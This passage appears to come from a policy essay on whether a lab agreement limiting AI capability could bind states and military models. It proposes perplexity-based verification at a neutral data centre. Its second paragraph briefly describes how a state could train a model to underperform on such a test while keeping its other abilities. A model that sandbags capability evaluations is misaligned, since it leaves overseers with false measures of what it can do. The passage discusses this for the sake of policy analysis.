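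An agreement among labs would not bind a government that trained its own model. OpenAI writes that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems", which gives them a reason to exceed whatever limit the companies set. The agreement could still constrain armed forces that buy the labs' models, but NSPM-11 already allows American agencies to develop their own. The labs would also have to decide whether the limit covers a model they train under a classified contract. Kaplan's objections concern how to measure capability and do not answer that question.

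A limit on perplexity could in principle extend to military models. A state could submit a secret model to the neutral data centre, where computers would measure how well it predicts a set of texts and report only the score. Kaplan's warning about gaming would matter even more for states than for companies, because a state could train its model to do badly on the test while keeping its other abilities.
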